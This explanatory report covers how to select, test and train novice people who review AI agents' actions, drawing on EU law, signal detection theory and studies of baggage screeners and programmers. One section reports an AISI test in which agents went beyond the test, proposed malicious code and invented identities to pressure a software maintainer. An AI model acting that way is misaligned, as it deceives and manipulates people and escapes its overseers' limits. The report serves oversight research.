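# Training novice human overseers to supervise AI agents reliably at scale

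## What reviewers of AI agents do, and why many are novices

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little instruction on each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents, and they assign people, called reviewers, to approve the agents' actions, watch the work or check the results. Many reviewers are novices, with no professional expertise in the agent's task or in AI. A reviewer's job is to catch faults, meaning actions or results that someone ought to stop, correct or report. Researchers have run few experiments on how to select, train and organise novices for this work, so much of the relevant evidence comes from older jobs, such as airport baggage screening, in which people look for rare problems in a long stream of items.

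### An agent and its action log

A chatbot answers in text, while an agent also changes things in other systems. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) explain that a large language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and an "action layer" carries it out through databases, files, web browsers and other tools. The model also chooses which procedure to follow, so the user delegates some judgement as well as labour. Errors can arise when the model misreads the goal, and also when the action layer carries out the plan on real records and software.

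Suppose that a shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and change account records. A customer writes that a white kettle arrived cracked, and adds a new home address. The agent's action log, the step-by-step record of what it did, might look like this:

1. Read message: white kettle cracked on arrival; customer has moved, new address given.
2. Search accounts by e-mail address: one match.
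3. Open latest order: white kettle, €45; steel kettle, €85; delivered 12 days ago.
4. Read refund rules: full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.
5. Issue refund of €85. Payment system: success.
6. Change delivery address. Account system: success.
7. Send confirmation and close the case.

The agent refunded the price of the wrong kettle. This is a silent fault, meaning that it triggers no error message or failed test, and the customer may well not complain. A reviewer can find it only by comparing lines 1, 3 and 5.

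Real logs can be far longer. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. In the study, researchers asked the system which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this question, and the log was 7,230 words long. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read it.

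### Three forms of oversight

Reviewers can approve individual actions before the agent takes them, monitor the work live, or check it afterwards. For the refund agent, the three jobs look roughly like this.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | One proposed action, such as a refund above a set amount, often with a short summary of the case | Say yes or no, or send the agent back with a correction |
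| Live monitoring | Log entries as they appear, perhaps from several cases at once | Pause the agent, redirect it or take over the case |
| Checking afterwards | The whole log and the result | Reverse the refund, restore the old record, report the fault |

Before any reviewing begins, someone has to set the agent's limits, including which records it may open, how much it may pay out, and which actions need a person's consent. Passi and Singh call this steering and count approvals as part of live monitoring. A novice will often work within limits that other people chose, and those limits determine how many requests the novice receives.

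An approval request stops the agent until a person says yes or no, so the reviewer can still prevent a mistake. But the request shows the reviewer very little. "Refund €85 for a damaged kettle, delivered 12 days ago?" looks reasonable to anyone who has not seen the customer's message. Passi and Singh argue that software makers favour such prompts partly because they are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

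Reviewers who monitor an agent live have more to look at and less time to do it. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, the lead researcher coped by checking one pattern in a plot. The agent had to classify the leg movements of walking flies, and because a fly's left and right legs alternate, one line on the plot should rise as the other falls. If it did not, something earlier had gone wrong. A comparable display for the refund agent would put the item in the complaint next to the item on the refund. Passi and Singh suggest that experts may want detailed records while novices may need automatic alerts and simplified summaries, though they did not test this. Summaries can also hide errors, as "refunded damaged kettle" would hide the one in line 5.

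A reviewer who checks an agent's work afterwards has the full record and doesn't have to keep up with a running agent, but by then money may already be lost. According to Passi and Singh, the relevant information is also scattered across plans, tool calls and stored memory, and it often doesn't show why the agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint. The agent's own explanations are a poor substitute because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

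Passi and Singh list four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Training can supply much of the knowledge, but the other three depend mostly on the software and the employer, so there is a limit to what any course for novices can achieve.

### Who the reviewers are

Customer service shows how ordinary employees become reviewers. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer-service roles and had its remaining 5,000 support workers share their roles with AI agents. *Before you cut your contact center workforce for AI agents* (CX Network, 2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only about 20 percent of service leaders had reduced staff because of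 AI, so in most call centres the people who used to answer the calls are still there to supervise.

Vendors already describe the new job in their sales materials. ASAPP, which sells a customer-service agent, describes the role as guiding the agent during conversations, giving approvals and filling gaps in its knowledge. Salesforce's *3 AI-Supported Ways to Turn Contact Center Supervisors Into Indispensable Leaders* describes supervisors who oversee AI agents and human staff side by side and make quick decisions about escalation, which means passing a doubtful case to someone with more expertise or authority. These materials are useful for learning what the work involves, but they are not evidence that people do it well.

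Contractors form another group. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes senior staff who lost their jobs to AI and came back as contractors to supervise the software. They are not novices, because they know the task. A call-centre worker who has handled refunds for ten years is not a novice either, but a new hire in the same job is. McClune also mentions the hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts for OpenAI and grade the model's answers. Several of them reportedly lost the work because they had used AI to do the grading.

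Users also act as reviewers. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were always in control, because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that this relies on users for safety without giving them the means to supervise. Users don't have to pass an entry test or complete any training before asking an agent to book a holiday, for example.

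Experts cannot do all the reviewing because there is too much to read. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 cases a day and each log has 500 words, reading every log once would take almost 350 hours, a full working day for more than 40 people, not counting time spent looking up orders. An employer can have experts read only a sample, or only the large refunds, but then novices must review the rest or it goes unread. The employer also bought the agent to save labour. As Passi and Singh note, an agent loses much of its practical value if people must review every action.

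### What EU law requires of them

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which is "generally, the organisation using the technology" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The main duties on human oversight are in Articles 14 and 26 and cover only "high-risk" systems. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* summarises these as AI in product safety (Annex I) and AI in eight areas that include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III). An agent that sifts job applications is therefore high-risk, but the refund agent probably is not. Data Protection Report notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human reviewer is added.

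Article 14 addresses the provider. In the current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
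- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

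Neither article prescribes a test, a number of training hours or a minimum catch rate (the share of faults that reviewers flag). McClune complains that nobody explains how to meet the requirement or who the competent person is. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer hires them and sets their workload.

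The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026), an amending regulation, left the content of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed when they apply. Every rule in the Act was originally due to apply by August 2027. Both articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

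The same regulation weakened the only training duty that also applies to the refund agent. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Now they must take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

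### A person who stopped an agent

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case in which human review worked. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of agents' hacking skills in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and then invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

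The maintainer was in effect answering an approval request, because the code could not be added unless a person approved it. But AISI had not appointed the maintainer to oversee the agent, and a maintainer knows the project's code. A novice would have faced the same pressure with much less knowledge of the code to help resist it.

The other forms of oversight did less well. AISI had no live monitoring built for the test. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Over the following hours and days, AISI used automated scanning of the transcripts and expert analysis to find out what else had happened. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and pick out what deserves a closer look. Scientific American's *AI agents went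 rogue again* places the case among several recent tests that exposed gaps in how organisations monitor and contain agents. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on "human vigilance" where no reliable technical barrier existed.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have studied human vigilance in several occupations for decades. Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives. They have only seconds for each bag, and almost every bag is harmless. Radiologists and laboratory staff are experts, but they also search for something rare when they check scans and cell samples for signs of disease. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's written rules, and data annotators label text and images according to a written guide. Both groups do high-volume work, often as contractors, like the novices who review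 agents. Much of what researchers know about checklists comes from aviation and surgery.

The main difference is that a screener looks for an object in a picture, such as a weapon in a bag, while an agent's reviewer must judge whether a series of actions makes sense. For example, a log might show that the refund agent replaced the e-mail address on an account, sent a password link to the new address and paid a refund to a card that had been added an hour earlier. The shop's rules might allow each action on its own, but in that order they suggest that a thief is emptying the account.

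Passi and Singh saw a harder version in the laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the typical speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted margin. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team noticed only when it went through the steps. A novice who did not know how to do such an analysis could have read the whole log and approved it.

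Evidence about how people learn to recognise faults by their appearance, such as knives on an X-ray, will therefore apply poorly to agents. Findings about tiredness, rare targets and how readily people raise an alarm are more likely to hold for someone who reads logs, because they concern the reviewer more than the material. Moderation is the most similar task, since moderators also apply written rules to text. However, moderators can judge many posts individually, whereas line 5 of the kettle log looks wrong only when compared with lines 1 and 3.

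## How to measure whether reviewers catch faults

The AI Act requires competent reviewers but sets no minimum catch rate, and an employer who wants to set one first has to measure what share of faults its reviewers catch. Few employers seem to do this. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers largely judge agents by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy, and governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what each decision asks of them. The employer also has to measure how often reviewers flag sound work, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every fault.

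### Four outcomes

Each item either contains a fault or is sound, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains a fault | Catch | Miss |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct pass |

The catch rate, H, is the number of catches divided by the number of faults. The false alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound items. Calculating either rate requires knowing which items contain faults. In ordinary work nobody knows this, since a silent fault that the reviewer misses usually leaves no trace. Testers therefore add planted faults to the queue, along with items that experts have confirmed to be sound.

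They also need a rule for what counts as a catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a series of programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a silent fault. They counted a fault as caught only if the participant repaired it, which happened in 28 of 71 cases. In four more, participants recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Recognising the fault would be enough for a reviewer who can only approve or reject the work.

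A reviewer can also flag faulty work for the wrong reason. They might reject the €85 kettle refund because they wrongly think the 30-day limit has passed, without noticing that the agent refunded the wrong kettle. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models as overseers of other models, recorded a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer named the requirement that the work violated. Asking human reviewers to point to the faulty line would serve the same purpose.

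### Skill and readiness to flag

A reviewer may miss faults because they look like sound work, or because the reviewer wants strong evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a model in which each item gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. The impressions from sound items form a bell curve. Faults look worse on average, so the impressions from them form a second curve further to the right, which overlaps the first. The reviewer flags every item that looks worse than a certain threshold.

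Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At 0 the reviewer cannot tell faults from sound work at all. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point where the curves cross to the reviewer's threshold. It is 0 for a reviewer who leans neither way, and a higher value means fewer flags. Both follow from the two rates:

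d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Suppose a reviewer, Ana, catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound work. Her d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93, and her criterion, c, is 0.18. Ben has the same d′ but a stricter criterion of 0.94, so he catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags about 0.8% of sound work. He misses three times as many faults as Ana, yet as measured by d′ he is just as good at telling faults from sound work. A course on recognising faults may therefore do little for him. Telling him to flag work on weaker evidence, and no longer blaming him for false alarms, might help more.

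Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

Reviewers with nearly the same d′ can also differ in ways that matter to an employer. MRC CBU's lookup table, *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, gives a d′ of 2.56 for catching 90% of faults with a 10% false-alarm rate, and 2.58 for catching 99% with a 40% false-alarm rate. An employer therefore also needs c, which measures response bias, or the two raw rates.

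Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory to study human oversight of AI, and researchers have begun to do so. In the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024), participants checked information that an AI had extracted. What they were told beforehand and how the task presented the information both affected how well they found errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for looking beyond overall scores because an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst requires, and therefore which errors the analyst makes.

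Chen and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in AI overseers. They kept the work and the evidence the same and varied only the worker model's account of how carefully it had checked. The overseers caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average, however detailed the account. But as the detail grew, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct work to rejecting 96%. Human reviewers may react differently, but a test that counted only caught errors would not have shown this rise in false rejections.

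### When d′ misleads

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that this assumption fails for baggage screening. They had 71 professional screeners do an hour-long X-ray task twice. Half of the bags contained a weapon or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners worked faster and raised fewer alarms, both correct and false, and their d′ rose. They had probably become stricter about raising an alarm, and the formula counted part of that change as skill. Rarer threats are unlikely to have made them both faster and more skilful.

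An alternative measure, d_a, allows for curves of different widths:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The slope, s, is the standard deviation of the curve for sound items divided by that of the curve for faults. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports a slope of 0.65 for the screeners (95% interval 0.41 to 0.89). Buser and colleagues concluded that d_a with a slope of about 0.6 measures screeners' performance better than d′ does.

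They estimated the slope from the same two sessions, so the equal d_a values in those sessions are weak evidence. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* provides better evidence from two experiments that did not depend on the number of threats. In one, the researchers told participants to flag more or less readily, and in the other they used confidence ratings. In both, d′ wrongly indicated lower sensitivity when people flagged more readily.

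The choice of measure can reverse a judgment about a reviewer's skill. With a slope of 0.6, Ana's d_a is 2.75. Suppose she starts to require stronger evidence before flagging a fault, without losing any skill, until she catches only 70% of faults. Her d_a stays the same, but her false alarm rate falls to about 0.2% and her d′ rises from 2.93 to 3.43. An employer who tracked d′ would conclude that she had improved, although her misses had tripled. Ben also catches 70% of faults, but with 0.8% false alarms his d_a is only 2.38, so by this measure he is less skilled than Ana.

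The slope for people who read action logs is unknown. It may well be below 1, because some faults in a log are glaring and others nearly invisible, which would widen the curve for faults. Yes-or-no answers are not enough to estimate the slope. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that it can be estimated from graded ratings, for instance on a scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty". Without ratings, it is safest to compare the raw rates. A reviewer who catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms than a colleague is better on either measure. If one reviewer has more of both, the ranking may depend on the slope.

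The formula can't be used directly on perfect scores, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Buser et al. and Chen et al. both used a standard correction, which adds a half to the count and one to the total. A reviewer who catches 20 of 20 faults is then scored as 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

### What the rates mean when faults are rare

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of which are faults. The table compares how Ana, Ben, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would handle all 100,000 actions.

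| | Ana | Ben | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Sound actions flagged, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | about 810 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.8% | about 8% | no flags |
| Share of actions approved | 94.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 95.0% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Ana catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags only 5% of sound actions, but fewer than 2 in 100 of her flags are right because there are so many sound actions that 5% of them far outnumber the faults. In a test where half of the items contained faults, the same two rates would make about 95% of her flags right, so an employer can't estimate the workload of false alarms directly from such a test.

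If an expert needs five minutes to check each flag, checking Ana's flags takes 424 hours and checking Ben's takes about 74. Ana catches 20 more faults, so the extra 350 hours come to 17.5 hours per additional fault. That may be worthwhile when a fault lets a thief empty an account, and probably isn't for a €40 error on a kettle. The best criterion therefore depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, which the employer has to decide before calling either reviewer too strict or too lax.

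The share of correct decisions is a bad score for this job because the person who reads nothing ranks highest, as the bottom row shows.

### How many planted faults a claim needs

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from roughly 68% to 99%, so the reviewer could be excellent or just mediocre and lucky. With 90 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%.

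The higher the catch rate a reviewer must demonstrate, the longer the test has to be. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of faults, a reviewer must catch 59 in a row. A reviewer whose true rate was exactly 95% would do that with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. With 58 faults, the probability would be just over 5%. A single miss raises the requirement to 92 catches out of 93. If one action in 1,000 contains a natural fault, it would take about 59,000 actions to produce 59 of them, and someone would still have to find them all to score the reviewer.

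Comparing two training courses requires even more faults. If one course produces a catch rate of 80% and the other 90%, an experiment needs about 200 faults for each course to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All of these figures assume that each fault is a separate trial. An employer who shows one fault to 59 people learns a good deal about how often reviewers catch that fault, but very little about how often they catch other faults.

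Testers who rank individuals also look at reliability, which is how closely people's scores on one half of the items match their scores on the other half. A perfect match gives a reliability of 1. Buser analysed 1.2 million responses by 728 airport screeners to planted images of weapons and bombs. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images per screener, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well. A reviewer who reads 200 refund cases a day, 2% of them with planted faults, would need more than eight working weeks to see 170 planted faults.

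### Why easier measures fall short

The number of approvals is the easiest figure for companies to collect, but it is almost useless for measuring whether reviewers catch faults. If one in 1,000 actions has a fault, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who reads none of them approves 100%.

How often people check is also a poor measure of whether they catch faults. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent fault, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, yet they repaired fewer than half of the faults. Many re-ran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the fault but did not notice it.

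Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they catch faults. Two people who approve everything unread agree every time, and two people who each flag 1% of items at random agree on 98% of them. Disagreement is hard to interpret too. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who read the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because the radiologists differed in their criterion, meaning that some needed less evidence than others to call an image positive.

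Review time gives some indication of whether reviewers catch faults. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault. Buser and colleagues' screeners got faster over the hour with no loss of sensitivity. Review time can show that a reviewer who approved a 500-word log in ten seconds didn't read it, but not whether one who took four minutes looked at the right lines.

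Reviewers' own confidence is the least useful measure of whether they caught a fault. When Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, averaging 4.14 for catches and 3.49 for misses. Those ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's usual level, so they can't be used to compare reviewers. The researchers also recorded gaze and heart rate, but neither reliably separated catches from misses.

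### What makes a test set valid

Even a long test is no use if its faults differ from those reviewers see at work. Buser cites a finding that a third of the planted images in airport systems looked unrealistic, so screeners may have spotted some of them by flaws in the image. Reviewers could spot a planted refund fault in a similar way, for example because the customer has no earlier orders or a time stamp is out of sequence.

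Airports can check whether screeners' scores on planted images reflect their performance at the checkpoint by running covert tests, in which a person tries to carry a real weapon or a dummy bomb through. Buser compared 1,194 such tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners who did better on the images were also more likely to stop the objects in the covert tests, which is good evidence that the images measure something relevant. But the catch rate was higher on the images, so it overstated performance at the checkpoint. An employer of agent reviewers could run a similar check by having a colleague pose as a customer and letting a case that contains a fault go through the real system.

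Reviewers' expectations also affect how many faults they catch. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent faults that participants repaired rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, but one participant reported suspecting a trap and checking more carefully. People who know they are taking a test, or who meet a fault in every second item, will probably flag more than they do in ordinary work.

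The mix of faults in a test can change reviewers' scores more than training can. In the same experiment, the catch rate was 75% for a fault in a billing task, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 8% for a fault in another task. The same reviewers would average 68% on a test with nine faults as easy as the billing one for each hard one, and 15% if the proportions were reversed. The researchers had not noticed this difference in difficulty during their pilot. A test set should therefore reflect the kinds of fault that the agent actually commits, and testers should report the catch rate for each kind. For the refund agent, these might include wrong amounts, wrong accounts, broken rules and suspicious sequences of permitted actions.

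A test can't measure differences between reviewers if nearly all of them catch nearly every fault. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared two sets of planted images. With an easy set for cabin baggage, screeners' scores in one period correlated with their scores in another at 0.58 at most. With a harder set for hold baggage, the correlation between odd and even days exceeded 0.9 with six months of data. Difficulty probably explains only part of the difference. The hold-baggage system always showed a given bomb in the same bag, whereas the cabin system projected weapons onto whichever bag was being screened, so some screeners got harder combinations than others. This favours testing reviewers of AI agents on complete, fixed cases rather than on faults inserted into random logs.

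Test sets also become less reliable over time. At the airport that Buser studied, 92 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 in the first half-year, but 205 were needed by the eighth half-year, probably because catch rates had risen closer to 100%. Buser suggests regularly replacing some of the images, for example 10% a year.

The sound items in a test need as much care as the faults. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that when false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. A test should therefore include sound cases that look odd, such as a legitimate refund to a customer who has just moved house. An expert also has to check the alarms, because a novice may spot a genuine fault that nobody planted, and a careless scoring system would record that catch as a false alarm.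 In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage data, a screener who found a real weapon got the same entry as one who raised an alarm over a hairdryer.

Finally, testers should keep each person's results separate. In the cabin-baggage data, the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners, and the average would have described few of them. Similarly, a team's catch rate of 70% may mean that everyone is as strict as Ben, or that half the team catches 95% of faults and the other half catches 45%.

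## What people miss when they review the work of AI

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with 36 programmers gives the most detailed account of how people miss an agent's faults. The participants left 43 of 71 silent faults unrepaired, and the researchers traced each of the 43 to the point where the checking failed. Experiments with teachers, radiologists and paid online workers help explain such misses, although those participants checked an AI's answer or advice rather than an agent's work.

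### Silent faults and visible failures

Each participant had six short programming tasks, such as merging overlapping class bookings or adding up members' charges. A coding agent wrote the code directly into the file. The participant then had to run a set of automatic tests, and could also read the code, try it on examples or question the agent. The researchers told participants at the start that the tests covered only basic functions, so passing them did not prove that the code met every requirement.

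The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered correct code for one task, code with a silent fault for another, and code that visibly failed the tests for the third, with a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants. The silent faults were easy to overlook. In the booking task, for example, the code merged a class that ended at ten with another that began at ten in the same room, and only one of 12 participants caught this.

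Participants repaired 27.8% of the silent faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. They went beyond the compulsory tests in just over 90% of cases in both rounds, so they were not checking more often. But they recognised the fault in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. More of their checks also concerned the requirements of the task, though that increase was small enough to be chance.

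Participants were highly confident in 79% of their misses, and seeing their results did little to change their confidence. On tasks with a silent fault, it averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent fault came directly after a visible failure, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they repaired it in 1 of 11 cases (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that a single success undid the effect.

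The evidence for this is weak, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The drop to 9% is also larger than fading caution would explain, since participants who had not yet encountered a visible failure in that round caught about 39% of silent faults. Either the correct task falsely reassured people or these six did badly by chance. Overall, participants caught about two in five silent faults whether the visible failure came before or after, so an employer can't count on an agent's obvious mistakes to keep reviewers alert to the hidden ones.

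### Where the checking broke down

The researchers classified what participants asked the agent and what they tried out themselves, and combined this with the record of their other actions. The table shows how far participants got in checking the code in the 43 cases where a silent fault remained.

| Where the checking stopped | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 3 | 3 |
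| Checked in a general way, without aiming at a particular requirement | 14 | 9 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the fault | 3 | 2 |
| Produced output that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 4 | 1 |
| Recognised the fault, but did not repair it | 2 | 2 |
| All unrepaired silent faults | 26 | 17 |

These counts involve some judgment. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, the two agreed on 75% of it.

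Leaving out the four faults that participants recognised, the reasons for a miss are that the reviewer did not look, looked in the wrong place, or saw the evidence and misread it. A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge the work, which the table can't show because it can lie behind any of the rows. In the kettle case, where the agent refunded €85 for the steel kettle instead of €45 for the white one, the four failures might look like this:

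| Failure | What the reviewer does | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Approves the refund without opening the log | Shorter queues, planted faults, rules on breaks |
| Looking in the wrong place | Confirms that delivery was under 30 days ago and that the payment went through | A checklist, or a display that puts the complaint next to the refund |
| Seeing but misreading | Reads both prices and assumes that the €85 includes postage | Practice on realistic cases, with feedback |
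| Lacking the knowledge to judge | Notices the wrong kettle, but doesn't know whether the shop lets agents refund extra as compensation | Teaching the rules, testing people on them, escalation |

An employer who picks the wrong remedy may gain nothing. For example, more breaks will not much help a reviewer who already spends four minutes on every log but studies the wrong lines.

Only six of the 43 misses came from people who ran the compulsory tests and did nothing more. Such minimal checking is probably more common at work than that figure suggests, since the participants were in a laboratory, wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the system had been doing well. Some skipped checks deliberately. Others realised only later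 that they had skipped them, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist. Fatigue gives a reviewer who faces hundreds of approval requests a day another reason to check less.

Looking in the wrong place was far more common, accounting for 28 of the 43 misses. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Sensible-looking checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge, would not necessarily reveal this error. A participant had to find it by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

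Many participants handed this part of the work back to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases. Another asked it to write tests, then ran them. Relying on the agent's tests can work if the person understands what they cover. But a participant in a different task noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements mentioned them, and the code failed when the participant tried a mixed input.

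Keyboard records also suggest that people can be busy without checking the work. Participants who repaired a silent fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who repaired it may have been reading or thinking when they weren't typing, though the records can't confirm that.

### Seeing the evidence and misreading it

Programmers also miss errors when they have very little code to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers reviewed ten items each. Each item had a short function, a description of what it should do, and one AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong.

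The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In signal detection terms, a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. The programmers were only slightly better than chance at telling wrong assertions from right ones. They also leaned towards accepting, even though, unlike a reviewer who meets one fault in 1,000 actions, they had no reason to expect most items to be sound.

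One function had to return the numbers that two lists share, in order and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it seemed to restate this description, but it gave an error if a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Ten programmers thought aloud while judging such items, and they often compared the assertion with the description phrase by phrase. This method works badly when an assertion matches the description's wording but not its logic.

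Some items included a plain-English comment explaining the assertion, but on average the comments did not help. Programmers who saw inaccurate or incomplete comments judged less accurately than those who saw exact ones, and were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 versus 3.99). Similarly, a reviewer who compares an agent's summary, such as "refunded damaged kettle", with the customer's complaint will find that they match.

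Misreading was rarer in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Participants recognised the fault in 30 of the 35 cases where they had produced output that exposed it. However, they had chosen the test themselves and probably had a result in mind. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had to find the problem in a line that someone else had written, which is closer to what a reviewer does when reading an action log.

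### Lacking the knowledge to judge

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked an AI's answers in fields they did not know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The AI, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

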